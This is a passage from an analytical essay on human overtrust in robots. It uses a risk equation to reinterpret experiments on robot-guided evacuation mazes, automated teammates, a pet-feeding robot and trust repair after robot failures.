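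Such a belief can still do harm later, when the stakes rise or the robot gets worse. It can do harm immediately if the person has other decisions to make besides whether to follow. Suppose someone with a tolerance of 40 would follow the first robot either way. If she knows that it fails on 30% of trips, she notes the exits as she passes, so a failure leaves her with 50 instead of 0. Her loss is then 50 and her actual risk is 15. If she thinks it fails on 5% of trips, she doesn't note the exits, and her actual risk is 30. Similarly, a driver who thinks her car's automation hardly ever fails has little reason to watch the road, and is less able to take over when it does fail. Underestimating the probability can therefore increase the loss, so the two factors are not always independent. The three-term formula still holds for the resulting values, but in a causal explanation, part of the loss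 would have to be attributed to her belief about probability.

Overtrust can also lead to a better choice. A cautious person with a tolerance of 10 would refuse to follow the second guide robot if she knew its risk was 15. If she thought the risk was 8, she would follow it and end up with 85 on average instead of 80. She overtrusts the robot because her estimate is too low, but this error makes up for a tolerance that is too low for the situation.

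### Errors that cancel

The two estimates can also be wrong in opposite directions. In the smoke-filled building, a nervous visitor with a tolerance of 40 thinks a failure by the first robot would mean a loss of 300, when the true loss is 100. She is also impressed by the robot's casing and thinks it fails on 10% of trips, when it fails on 30%. Her estimated risk is 300 × 0.10 = 30, which equals the true risk of 100 × 0.30 = 30.

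Her errors are large, but they sum to nothing:

Gap = −200 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 300 − 200 × 0.20 = −20 + 60 − 40 = 0

She follows the robot, which is the better choice because following is worth 70 on average and going alone is worth 50. A member of staff then truthfully tells her that the robot fails on 30% of trips. Her estimate of the risk rises to 90, so she refuses to follow and ends up with 50 on average instead of 70. The true statement makes her worse off because it corrects only one of two errors that were balancing each other. If the member of staff had instead corrected her idea of the loss, her estimate would have dropped to 10, and she would have kept following the robot but underestimated the danger.

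Under the risk-based definition, the nervous visitor did not overtrust the robot at the start. By Okamura's test, she did, because she thinks it succeeds 90% of the time when it actually succeeds 70% of the time. That test leaves out the loss, as does any measure that compares trust only with capability. The risk-based definition is the useful one for the choice in front of her, but she will still hold the same belief about the robot in the next building. If she judges the loss there correctly, at 100, she will estimate the risk at 10 when it is 30. She will then overtrust the robot, because no error about the loss will offset her error about its success rate.

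Overestimating one factor may not fully offset underestimating the other. A person who thinks a failure would do twice as much harm as it really would will still underestimate the risk if she puts the probability at less than half its true value. The two-part definition therefore lists ways overtrust can arise, but someone who underestimates just the probability or just the harm has not necessarily overtrusted the robot. To find out whether she has, we need to multiply her two estimates and compare the product with the actual risk.

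This makes overtrust harder to diagnose from a questionnaire. If researchers ask only how reliable people think a robot is, they learn about one factor but not how an exaggerated fear of the consequences affects the other.

### Where experience comes in

Wagner and colleagues predict that a person's risk assessment and decision to trust a robot depend on the robot's past behaviour, the type and amount of the loss, and the person's own attitude to risk. Past behaviour enters their equation only indirectly, as evidence the person uses to estimate the probability of failure.

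Giving experience its own factor in the equation would count the same evidence twice. Suppose a person expects a loss of 40 if the robot fails. After seeing it go wrong several times, she raises her estimate of the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.30, so her estimated risk rises from 2 to 12. Doubling that result to account for her bad experiences would give 24, but those experiences had already raised the probability.

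Experience is one of several things that affect a person's estimate of the probability, and some of the others act before the person has met the robot. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, exposure to fictional robots raises people's expectations of real ones, and a cute face makes a robot seem more trustworthy. Misconceptions about how a machine works also affect the estimate. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* sorts overtrust into four types, by whether the driver is wrong about the system's foundation, purpose, process or performance. All four are beliefs about the system, so in the risk equation they would mostly explain why the estimated probability is too low, but not why a driver who fully understands the system underestimates how badly a crash would hurt her.

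Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) warn in *The Development of Overtrust* that repeated good experience does not guarantee that a robot is reliable. If a robot fails on 30% of trips and the failures are independent, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 0.34. About a third of new users would see no failures in their first three trips.

Wagner and colleagues also allow a person's tolerance, θ, to depend on her earlier experiences in similar situations. They cite the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi on people whose traumatic relationships have left them unable to trust anyone. After a robot fails, a person might therefore refuse it because she now thinks it fails more often, or because she has become less willing to take the same risk. With an estimated risk of 2 and a tolerance of 10, she would refuse if her estimate rose to 12 or her tolerance fell to 1.

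An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the person's belief about the robot or her tolerance for risk has changed. A new belief about one robot should have little effect on whether she follows a human guide, while a lower tolerance should make her warier of both. Only the change in belief affects the gap between estimated and actual risk. If her tolerance falls and her estimate stays at 2, she overtrusts the robot as much as before, even though she will no longer go near it.

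### What is the actual risk of a single trip?

The calculation assumes that each trip has an actual risk, which the estimate can differ from. But on any one trip the robot either leads the person out or doesn't, so nobody observes a 30% risk of failure. The same issue arises more generally in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, where Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues represent trust as a belief about another party's trustworthiness. They hold that this belief should correspond to how trustworthy the party actually is, which requires an actual value to compare it with.

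A natural answer is to count how often the robot fails on similar trips, but the result depends on which trips we regard as similar. As an example, we can take a log of 1,000 trips by one guide robot and assume for simplicity that every failure causes a loss of 100.

| Trips counted | Number of trips | Failures | Failure probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 1,000 | 39 | 0.039 | 3.9 |
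| Trips in smoke | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Trips in smoke, clean lens | 75 | 6 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Trips in smoke, dirty lens | 25 | 24 | 0.96 | 96 |

A person who estimates the risk at 2 underestimates it on every row, but with a tolerance of 10, her mistake changes her choice only on some rows. She would still have followed the robot if she had used the correct risk for all trips or for smoky trips with a clean lens. She should have refused based on the risk for all smoky trips or for those with a dirty lens.

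Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Using the narrowest class doesn't solve it, because a class defined by every detail of her trip would contain only that trip, and the failure probability would be 0 or 1. Anyone whose robot failed would then have overtrusted it unless she had been certain it would fail, and nobody could overtrust a robot that happened to succeed. Inagaki's definition comes close to this for cars, since it treats the automation as either able or unable to handle the task. That is reasonable for a fixed limit, such as an exoskeleton that cannot climb stairs or a car that cannot detect a certain kind of obstacle. It works badly for a robot whose sensors sometimes misread a corridor for reasons nobody can predict.

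In practice, the actual risk has to be the risk calculated from the best information anyone has about the situation. In the smoky corridor, that means the second row if nobody has looked at the lens, and the third or fourth if a technician has. Overtrust is then a disagreement between two estimates, one better informed than the other. The concept is therefore less absolute than the phrase "true risk" suggests, and anyone who claims overtrust should specify whose figures they are relying on. But the concept isn't arbitrary, because someone who thinks the robot fails on 2% of smoky trips is wrong by any of the three rows that describe smoke.

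The choice of trips to compare also affects what people can learn from a failure. Wagner and colleagues discuss this for participants who followed a robot in a staged emergency after watching it take a roundabout route to a meeting room. The participants may not have seen the detour as a sign of how the robot would behave in an evacuation. The detour is weak evidence about the probability of failure in an evacuation if guiding visitors and guiding evacuees are different tasks, but strong evidence if both depend on the same navigation software. Participants would need to know something about the software to tell which is true.

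A single outcome doesn't show whether a person overtrusted the robot. Suppose a hundred people follow a robot that fails on 30% of trips, and each believes it fails on 5%. About seventy will arrive safely, but they overtrusted the robot as much as the thirty or so who didn't. If a robot does fail on 5% of trips, about one in twenty people who estimate its failure rate correctly will still get lost. Accident reports are a poor guide to how common overtrust is because they leave out people who took the same risk and came to no harm.

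A person can also be wrong without having reasoned badly. The word "warranted" in the definition from *The perils of Pollyanna* suggests comparing trust with what the trustor had reason to believe. Someone who has seen three good trips and has no access to the log may have decent grounds for a low estimate of the risk. She overtrusts the robot when her estimate is compared with the log, but she may not when it is compared with her own evidence. Actual risk is the right standard for predicting harm, since she will get lost just as often however sensible her reasons were. Her evidence is a more useful standard for choosing a remedy, because someone who hasn't seen the log needs access to it, while someone who has read and ignored it needs a different kind of help.

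The actual loss is hard to determine for a different reason. It is the difference in value to her between two outcomes, only one of which will happen. She may be wrong about the facts, such as how quickly a corridor fills with smoke, and a fire officer can correct her. She may also be wrong about how much an injury would matter to her, but an outsider has much less authority to correct her on that. Two people who follow the same robot can therefore face different actual risks, as the player with a bad back and the other players do in the trust fall.

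In laboratory studies, the actual loss is usually close to zero because ethical rules prevent researchers from putting participants in real danger. The smoke in the staged emergency, for example, was harmless. Taken literally, the risk equation implies that a participant who believed in the fire and followed the robot overestimated her risk. To call her behavior overtrust, researchers have to use the loss that a real fire could cause, but some participants in that experiment said they had not felt in immediate danger.

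## Do higher stakes change how far people trust a robot?

If people weigh risk when deciding whether to follow a robot, how much they stand to lose if it fails should affect their decision. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to escape from a simulated maze with or without a robot guide. In one experiment a quick exit earned a cash bonus, and in the other it saved the life of the participant's character.

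### The maze

The maze looked like an office building with a single exit. Participants, recruited through the online job site Mechanical Turk, saw it in first person and moved with the arrow keys. After a practice session, they saw examples of how people had fared with and without a robot, then chose whether to use one. They went through the maze, answered a short survey that asked whether they had trusted the robot, and chose again whether to use a robot before a second maze.

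The robot behaved in one of three ways. It led her to the exit within about 30 seconds, wandered and found the exit after about 90 seconds, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. It behaved the same way in the second maze, though she did not know in advance that it would. Robinette and colleagues had piloted other kinds of failure but dropped them because people took too long to notice. When the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

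In the bonus experiment, each maze had a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the emergency experiment, participants received a message to leave the building immediately, a timer counted down from 60 seconds, and anyone still inside when it ran out did not survive.

In the examples, both experiments had the same structure. With the bonus, people with a good robot typically earned $1, people with a bad robot earned nothing, and people on their own earned about $0.50. In the emergency, survival was likely with a good robot, unlikely with a bad one and about an even chance alone. In both experiments, following the robot is therefore as good as going alone when the robot has a 0.50 chance of failing. A participant who cared only about her average result would make the same choice in both if she thought the robot equally likely to fail. But the risk equation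 predicts that participants will follow the robot less in the emergency if survival matters more to them than a dollar and their tolerance for risk doesn't rise to match.

| | $1 bonus | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 106 | 129 |
| Chose the robot in the first maze | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Fall in following after a good robot | 17 points | 3 points |
| Fall in following after a bad robot | 30 points | 50 points |
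| Fall in reported trust after a bad robot | 53 points | 53 points |

The share of people who initially chose the robot was 15.1 percentage points lower in the emergency. Many participants explained that they were unwilling to let a machine decide whether they survived. In 2014, the group had predicted that danger would instead make people more willing to follow the robot.

After a bad robot, following fell by 50 points in the emergency and by 30 with the bonus. These figures understate how much more the robot's failure mattered in the emergency, because some people with the bonus also stopped following a good robot, mostly to try the maze for themselves. In the second maze, following was 47 points lower with the bad robots than with the good one in the emergency, but only 13 points lower with the bonus, a difference that could easily be chance.

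Reported trust fell by the same amount in both experiments, but the higher stakes seem to have affected whether people acted on that loss of trust. The correlation between reporting trust and using the robot in the second maze was 0.42 with the bonus and 0.75 in the emergency.

These comparisons are weaker than comparisons within a single experiment. Robinette and colleagues ran the bonus experiment first and designed the emergency in response to it, so they did not assign people at random between the two. They also changed the time limit, replaced the word "maze" with "building", and gave the robot emergency signs and two waving arms. Any of these changes could have affected how many people followed the robot.

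### Using a robot without trusting it

In the bonus experiment, 42 of the 60 people who had a bad robot used it again, and 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such people thought the robot was better than no guidance. The comments published in 2017 suggest that the main reason was curiosity, which twelve of the 20 mentioned, while only two said the robot was better than going alone. Money was the most important motive for only about half of the participants in this experiment, and the rest were split between saving time and having fun.

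Neither reason amounts to overtrust. Suppose that seeing what the robot does next is worth $0.60 to a curious participant. Following it is worth $1.60 to her if it succeeds and $0.60 if it fails, while going alone is worth $0.50. She does better by following it in either case, so she can judge the robot correctly and still use it. Her situation also doesn't meet the conditions for trust, which require that a failure leave her worse off than going alone. A participant who expects to get lost without help may also follow the robot despite judging it correctly, because she has little to lose.

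The better candidates for overtrust are among the 22 people who used the bad robot again and said they trusted it. Six of them had not realised that it performed poorly, and another six thought it would do better the second time. Both groups misjudged the probability of failure, which doesn't show whether people underestimate the loss.

Participants' curiosity also makes it unclear how large the loss felt in the emergency. Robinette and colleagues quote participants who took it seriously, such as one who wrote "Burning building, needed to get out". But 31 people followed a bad robot a second time in the emergency, and they cited curiosity 13 times in their comments. People in a real fire would be very unlikely to follow a bad guide just to see where it went. Some participants compared surviving to getting a high score in a video game. The emergency may have changed behaviour mainly by giving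 everyone the same goal, whereas the bonus left people free to play for money, speed or fun.

Running the experiment online may matter less than running it as a simulation. *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?* tested the same task, a simulated drive around a college campus, both online and in person and found similar trends in people's decisions. But neither group was in a moving car, so the comparison doesn't show how people would behave in real danger.

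### Larger losses of the same kind

The maze experiments compare two kinds of loss but do not show what happens when the same kind of loss gets bigger. Wagner and colleagues called this an open question for robots in 2018. By then, the psychologist Tyler Shaw had tested it with automation, in work for the US Air Force. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 30 people received $50 each and then played a seven-minute air-defence game. Those who scored below a set standard would lose $10 in one group and $40 in the other.

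In Shaw's study, each participant controlled four drones and defended one zone, while an automated teammate controlled four more and defended another. Participants could step in and destroy enemies in the teammate's zone, and Shaw treated frequent intervention as a sign of low trust. Those with $40 at stake intervened more often than those with $10.

Intervening earned more points on average if the teammate missed more than a quarter of the time, assuming that the participant herself never missed and lost no points in her own zone by doing so. She gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed a red enemy in its own zone, gained 30 if she destroyed it there herself, and lost 30 if it reached the no-fly zone. Leaving the enemy to a teammate that misses with probability p therefore earns 50 − 80p points on average, which equals the 30 points for intervening when p is 0.25. Orange enemies were worth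 half as much, with the same break-even point.

This calculation doesn't include the amount of money at stake. The best way to reach the required score is the same for $10 as for $40, so the extra interventions must have some other cause. People may have become more cautious about the teammate, or they may have tried harder. Shaw concludes that people with more to lose may rely on automation too little and do unnecessary work. He notes in support that the $40 group did not score significantly higher, although it let fewer enemies through. But he gives neither the statistical test results nor the teammate's failure rate, so we cannot tell how many of the interventions were unnecessary.

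Satterfield (2016), in *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation that Shaw supervised, also compares trust in an autonomous teammate at low and high risk. It may well describe the same experiment, so the two can't safely be counted as independent evidence. Across two studies, Satterfield found that trust fell when people saw the automation fail in training, but got mixed results on whether trust fell as risk rose.

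The stakes also affected how trust and behaviour were connected in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), which gave 88 people a flight task and a warning system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Each person was in a high-risk or low-risk group and had a system prone to either false alarms or missed problems. More false alarms made people less likely to respond to an alarm. Aspects of trust helped explain the effect of false alarms on behaviour, but only in the high-risk group. This resembles the maze results, where reported trust predicted behaviour better in the emergency. However, there were only about 22 people for each combination of risk and type of error.

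Higher stakes don't always make people rely less on machines. In a 2012 experiment by Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes, 40 people received advice from a human and an automated tool, and they relied more on the tool when the risk was higher. *In Automation We Trust?* (2016) questions this result because the human's recommendations may not have been consistent. In that study, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a map and an intelligence officer recommended different ones. Students who rated the situation as riskier trusted the officer more, but they didn't trust the map any more or less than other students did. The study can't show how changing the stakes would affect trust, because every student had the same task and rated its risk only after choosing.

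Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) review six studies of trust in AI advice in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. One of these, *Trusting under risk* (Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, 2024), varied the risk and compared human with AI advisers. According to the review, high risk lowered people's trust in the AI relative to the human, but it affected the trust they reported more than how far they relied on the advice. A questionnaire alone could therefore exaggerate how much higher stakes protect people from following bad advice.

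### Different ways to raise the stakes

Some of this disagreement may arise because researchers use "higher risk" to mean different things. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker argue that experiments on trust in automation need to separate three things that are often called risk. Relational risk is the risk a person sees in depending on a particular partner, situational risk is the risk she sees in the circumstances, and risk-taking propensity is her general readiness to take risks. In the studies they reviewed, people who saw more relational risk trusted the automation much less, while situational risk affected whether people behaved as if they trusted it.

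In the risk equation, relational risk is roughly the estimated loss multiplied by the estimated failure probability, and propensity is part of the tolerance θ. Situational risk can enter in more than one place, because it can make the robot's failure more harmful and can also make going without the robot more dangerous. The example of the guide robot in the unfamiliar building shows why an experimenter needs to say which of these has changed.

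| Change | Robot performs | Robot fails | Going alone | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0.20 |
| A failure does more harm | 100 | −100 | 80 | 0.10 |
| Going alone is worse | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Every outcome matters ten times as much | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 0.20 |

All three changes raise the stakes in some sense. Someone who cares only about average outcomes has reason to demand a better robot after the first change and to accept a worse one after the second, while the third makes no difference to her. Someone with a fixed tolerance for risk will also be less willing to follow the robot after the third change, because the loss is ten times as large.

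The maze experiments and Shaw's game are closest to the third change, since the stakes rose for every outcome together. People who became more cautious probably did so because their tolerance had not risen in proportion to the stakes. A real fire would make a robot's failure more harmful, but it would also make it harder to escape alone. Whether people should follow the robot more or less readily in a fire depends on which effect is larger, and the maze results don't establish which is.

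### Why laboratory stakes are low

Most experiments on trust use money as the loss because ethics boards rule out serious harm. Wagner and colleagues suspect that this is why researchers have studied the loss term so little, and they report that losing money often isn't enough to make people think about risk. Shaw chose $40 for the high-risk group because earlier research by Fieke Harinck and colleagues suggested that people start to feel losses especially strongly at about that amount. The bonus in the maze was $1, and Robinette and colleagues eventually paid everyone the full amount, no matter how long they had taken to escape.

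The same sum can also be a bigger risk for some people than for others. Robinette and colleagues note that investing $10 is riskier for a destitute student than for someone wealthy. Two people in the same experimental group can therefore face different risks, which an experimenter who records only the dollar amount will miss.

Simulating higher stakes avoids the ethical problem, but it is then uncertain how much participants think they could lose, because that depends on how far they go along with the story. The danger in the emergency maze was to a character on a screen, and the smoke in the group's later staged emergency was harmless. Fike and colleagues found the same difficulty in research on AI advice, where several studies described a situation as risky although nothing was at stake.

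### Do people underestimate how bad a failure would be?

Moderate evidence suggests that people respond to the size of a loss. They were more cautious in the emergency maze and in Shaw's game, but both results have other possible explanations, and findings elsewhere are mixed. The evidence that people underestimate the loss is much weaker, because these experiments were not designed to detect it.

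In the maze and in Shaw's game, the experimenters told participants what they stood to lose. Someone who reads that a slow exit will cost her $1 is unlikely to underestimate that loss. To test whether people underestimate severity, researchers would have to let participants judge the consequences of a failure themselves, then compare those judgments with the actual consequences.

A weak response to higher stakes does not show that people underestimate the risk, either. Suppose a person thinks a robot fails on 5% of trips, and the loss from a failure doubles from 100 to 200. Her estimated risk rises from 5 to 10, but both are below her tolerance of 12, so she follows the robot both times. She looks indifferent to severity, although she has taken the larger loss fully into account. Someone else might follow both times because she never realised that the loss had doubled. An experimenter who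 records only who follows could not tell these two people apart.

People can also become more cautious as the stakes rise and still underestimate the loss. If the true loss rises from 100 to 1,000 and a person's estimate rises from 40 to 200, she becomes more cautious, but her estimate drops from 40% of the true loss to 20%. The caution people showed in the emergency maze therefore doesn't rule out serious underestimation in a real emergency.

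The survey of parents of children who might use exoskeletons addresses the question more directly, because it concerns injuries that could really happen. The parents who expected their children to run, jump or climb in the device may have underestimated how badly a fall could hurt a child, but they may equally have thought that the device would prevent falls. Their expectations alone don't show whether they misjudged the severity of a fall or its likelihood.

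## How does experience shape people's estimate of a robot's reliability?

A person who has never used a robot can only guess how often it fails, and each use gives her reason to revise that guess. Wagner and colleagues note that a trustor's model of the trustee may be very uncertain when they have just met and very certain after a long history.

### What one failure taught people in the maze

In both maze experiments, the share of participants who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points from the first round to the second after bad guidance. After good guidance, it fell by 4 points in the bonus version and rose by 3 in the emergency version. The 2018 article presents the 53% as a comparison with people who had a good robot, but in the original figures it is the change between rounds. In the second round, the share who reported trust was 40 points lower after bad guidance than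 after good guidance in the bonus version, and 55 points lower in the emergency version.

Whether this was an overreaction depends on how much people thought they knew beforehand. Probability theory has a simple rule for someone who begins by regarding every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely:

Estimated failure rate = (failures + 1) / (runs + 2)

Suppose a person enters the first maze estimating the robot's failure probability at 1/2, which is also the break-even probability in both experiments. One success would lower her estimate to 1/3, but one failure would raise it to 2/3, which is reason enough to stop using the robot. Another person might start with the equivalent of ten earlier runs, two of them failures. One more failure would raise her estimate from 20% to about 27%, which is still below break-even, so she should keep using the robot.

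The large fall in trust is therefore roughly what we would expect from people with little information about the robot. Participants who stopped trusting a bad robot were also right to do so, since each robot behaved the same way in both rounds. But the 53-point fall is in the share of people who trusted the robot, and it doesn't show how much anyone's estimate of its reliability changed. If many participants were only just willing to trust the robot, a small drop in their estimates would have been enough to change their answers. The question also couldn't detect growing confidence among people who had already said yes.

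Robinette and colleagues expected people to lose more trust in a robot that stopped in a corner than in one that wandered and eventually found the exit, but they found no significant difference. In the bonus experiment, 21 of 30 people used the robot again after each kind of failure. The researchers concluded that the manner of failure does not matter. The payoffs support only the narrower conclusion that it does not matter when the participant's loss is the same. The wandering robot took about 90 seconds, by which time the bonus was gone and the emergency timer had run out, so participants lost as much as they did with the robot that stopped.

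### Three good weeks and three bad days

People in the maze study had only one run to learn from before they chose again, whereas Ullrich and colleagues studied the effect of a long series of successes. Their 110 participants, mostly students or people with an academic background, imagined leaving a beloved cat at home with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day they chose between a day safari, with jungle pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the robot and call for help if it had failed. The cat could survive two and a half days without food.

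The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant went on safari throughout.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. The death rate was 51% for participants who owned a pet and 63% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

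Ullrich and colleagues also varied what people knew before the trip. Each participant watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully or badly, and read enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. People who saw the good video had an initial trust score of 6.5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw the bad one, but after a week of use the scores were 7.6 and 6.8. Initial trust differed by only 0.6 between people who read good and bad reviews, and this difference soon disappeared. Neither the video nor the reviews had a detectable effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. People apparently relied more on their own short experience than on that of other customers, although a large set of honest reviews would be better evidence.

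Trust rose steeply in the first week and slowly after that, roughly as the rule above predicts. Under that rule, seven good days lower the estimated failure rate from 50% to 11%, and the next fourteen lower it only to 4%. However, participants saw the feeding results only when they checked, which they did about eight times on average in the first three weeks, and eight successes justify an estimate of 10% rather than 4%.

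In the third week, participants checked on about a third of the days on average. If everyone had kept checking at that rate, on random days, and any check during the failure had saved the cat, about 30% of the cats would have died (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67). Instead, 58% died, so some participants were probably checking often while many others hardly checked at all.

It's less clear how many of these people overtrusted the robot in the risk-based sense. Ullrich and colleagues count using a system beyond its capabilities as overtrust, whatever the user believes, and they didn't ask participants how likely the robot was to fail. Some participants may have skipped the checks because the safari was more fun and the cat was imaginary. The researchers also acknowledge the possible objection that the test was unfair because anybody would trust a machine with such a record.

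### What twenty flawless runs can show

Suppose a person has followed a guide robot twenty times without a failure. If she started with no opinion about its failure rate, she would now estimate it at 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The same record of twenty completed trips could also come from a much worse robot. If each trip is independent of the others, a robot that fails on 10% of its trips has a 12% chance of completing twenty in a row (0.90²⁰). A robot that fails on 14% of trips would do so about 5% of the time, and 5% is the usual cut-off below which statisticians reject a possibility.

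| Flawless runs | Estimated failure rate | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of this record if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% | 0.003% |

If a failure causes a loss of 100 and the robot fails 10% of the time, the risk is 10. A person who has seen only twenty successful runs estimates it at 4.5. She overtrusts the robot because, by chance, it failed less often than usual while she was watching.

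Even in ideal conditions, people who reason well from a robot's successes will sometimes overtrust it, though they have no general bias towards overtrust. Suppose the failure rates of a large number of robots are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The robots that complete their first twenty runs will have an average failure rate of 4.5%, so users who estimate 4.5% will be right on average. But about 38% of these robots fail more often than that, and their users will overtrust them. The other 62% fail less often, and their users will slightly undertrust them.

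People would be biased if they treated 4.5% as a firm figure or rounded it down to zero. Ullrich and colleagues suggest several psychological reasons why they might, including wishful thinking and seeking evidence that confirms what they already believe. Their study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

### Fewer checks and new tasks

A good record can also lead a person to check the robot less often, which can increase the risk even if her estimate of the failure rate is right. Suppose a feeding robot has a 10% chance of breaking down during a holiday. An owner who checks every day would catch the problem early and lose only 5, while one who never checks would lose 100, so their risks are 0.5 and 10. If the first owner stops checking but still expects a breakdown to lose her only 5, she estimates the risk at 0.5 when it has risen to 10. More information about the robot's reliability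 would not correct this error, because she is wrong only about the size of the loss.

People can also misjudge a robot's reliability by assuming that its record on one task applies to another. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that some Tesla drivers had good experience with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, in one situation and concluded that it could handle others. They expect rising trust to lead people to use a system in less suitable conditions, such as on a winding mountain road, where it is more likely to fail.

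More experience makes a lucky streak less likely to mislead a person, but experience in one condition can worsen her estimate for another. In the log of 1,000 trips by a guide robot, the robot failed on 9 of its 900 trips in clear air and on 30 of its 100 trips in smoke. A person who has made twenty trips in clear air without a failure estimates a failure rate of 4.5%. If she applies that estimate to a smoky corridor, she underestimates the failure rate by 25.5 percentage points. After a hundred such trips, her estimate falls to 1% and her error about smoke grows to 29 points.

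How much people's trust in a robot carries over to a new task depends on what they think they have learned about the robot. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala et al., 2019) tested this with 400 people recruited online. Each participant worked with a simulated drone and decided whether to let it choose where to go or to give up points to take control. Participants first saw the results of five searches the drone made for targets in different weather. A high-capability drone succeeded in rain 83% of the time, while a low-capability drone never did. The drone also either sought out risky locations or avoided them.

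Participants then decided whether to delegate two new tasks to the drone, without seeing any results. Mapping needed the same camera skill but involved a different goal, a choice between accuracy and coverage. Firefighting needed a new skill, but the drone again had to choose between safer and riskier options. Xie and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the drone's capability and its intentions seemed to carry over separately, and that both helped explain whether people delegated a new task. Overall trust in the drone was not enough to predict the decision.

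A single trust score is therefore a poor substitute for the estimated failure probability in the risk equation, because people may have a different estimate for each task. However, the experiment can't show that people carried over too much trust to the new tasks, because those tasks had no outcomes and so no true failure rate to compare with people's expectations.

### Why a failure moves trust more than a success

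Researchers often describe trust as slow to build and quick to collapse. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured both the gain and the loss of trust in 30 students working with a real four-legged robot. In one task, the robot delivered foam bricks for a small wall. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. The robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

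| Average trust (0 to 100) | After success | After failure | After apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

Trust was 65.3 before participants had worked with the robot. In the delivery task, success raised trust by 11.2 points from that level and failure lowered it by 19.5, about 1.7 times as much.

Someone who gives successes and failures equal weight would show nearly this same pattern, so it isn't clear evidence of a bias against failure. If the trust score is read as an estimated chance of success, a person who moves from 65.3% to 76.5% after one success is giving her first impression the weight of about two earlier runs. By the same arithmetic, one failure would then bring her down to 57.8%, close to the participants' average of 57.0. A trust score isn't a probability, so the close match may be partly luck. Even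 so, a person who expects success learns more from a failure because it surprises her more. After twenty flawless runs, for example, one more success lowers the estimated failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, while one failure raises it by about 4.2.

Equal weighting doesn't explain the drop in trust in the feeding robot. A participant who weighted all 28 days equally, including the three failures, should have estimated the failure rate at about 13%, down from the 50% she started with. Average trust instead fell to 3.4, below its starting value of 5.0. Three failures in a row may have convinced people that the robot had broken, in which case its earlier record was no longer relevant. More than half of the participants had also just lost a cat, which could have lowered their ratings regardless of how likely they thought another failure was.

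A computer simulation can show what follows from assumptions about trust, but not whether people behave that way. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), simulated people lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. Kalluri's benchmark for the ratio of loss to gain, taken from a meta-analysis, is about 1.5. Over whole simulated missions, however, total losses of trust were only 0.07 to 0.55 times total gains. Kalluri concludes that a larger reaction to each failure need not add up to a larger loss overall if trust can recover in between. This reasoning is sound, but trust in the model was also highest, at 73.2, for an unreliable robot whose team succeeded at only a third of its tasks. That result may reflect the model's rules more than how people behave.

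Trust can also grow while the robot keeps making errors. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported more trust in a small humanoid robot over several sessions, even though its error rate stayed constant. In another, professional dancers came to trust an erratic robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. People who know when a robot will fail can prepare for it, so they lose less even if it fails as often as before. The paper also cites evidence that the first failure reduces trust the most. The counting rule predicts this too, since three failures in a row raise the estimated chance of failure from 50% to 67%, 75% and then 80%.

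Most of these experiments measure trust with questionnaires. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) comes closer to measuring people's estimate of the probability that a robot will succeed. Participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each one they bet money either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss. If the two bets pay the same, choosing the robot implies that the participant thinks it will succeed more than half the time. In the usual psychological terms, a mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended, a slip is a good plan carried out badly, and a lapse is a forgotten step. Mistakes lowered the robot's perceived reliability less than slips or lapses did, and people even took some mistakes for successes. The kind of failure can therefore matter, at least when people can see the difference.

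### Repairing trust after a failure

In the betting experiment, later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability without an apology. The risk equation would justify this recovery because each success is new evidence about the failure rate. An apology is weaker evidence unless it comes with a reason to think the robot has changed.

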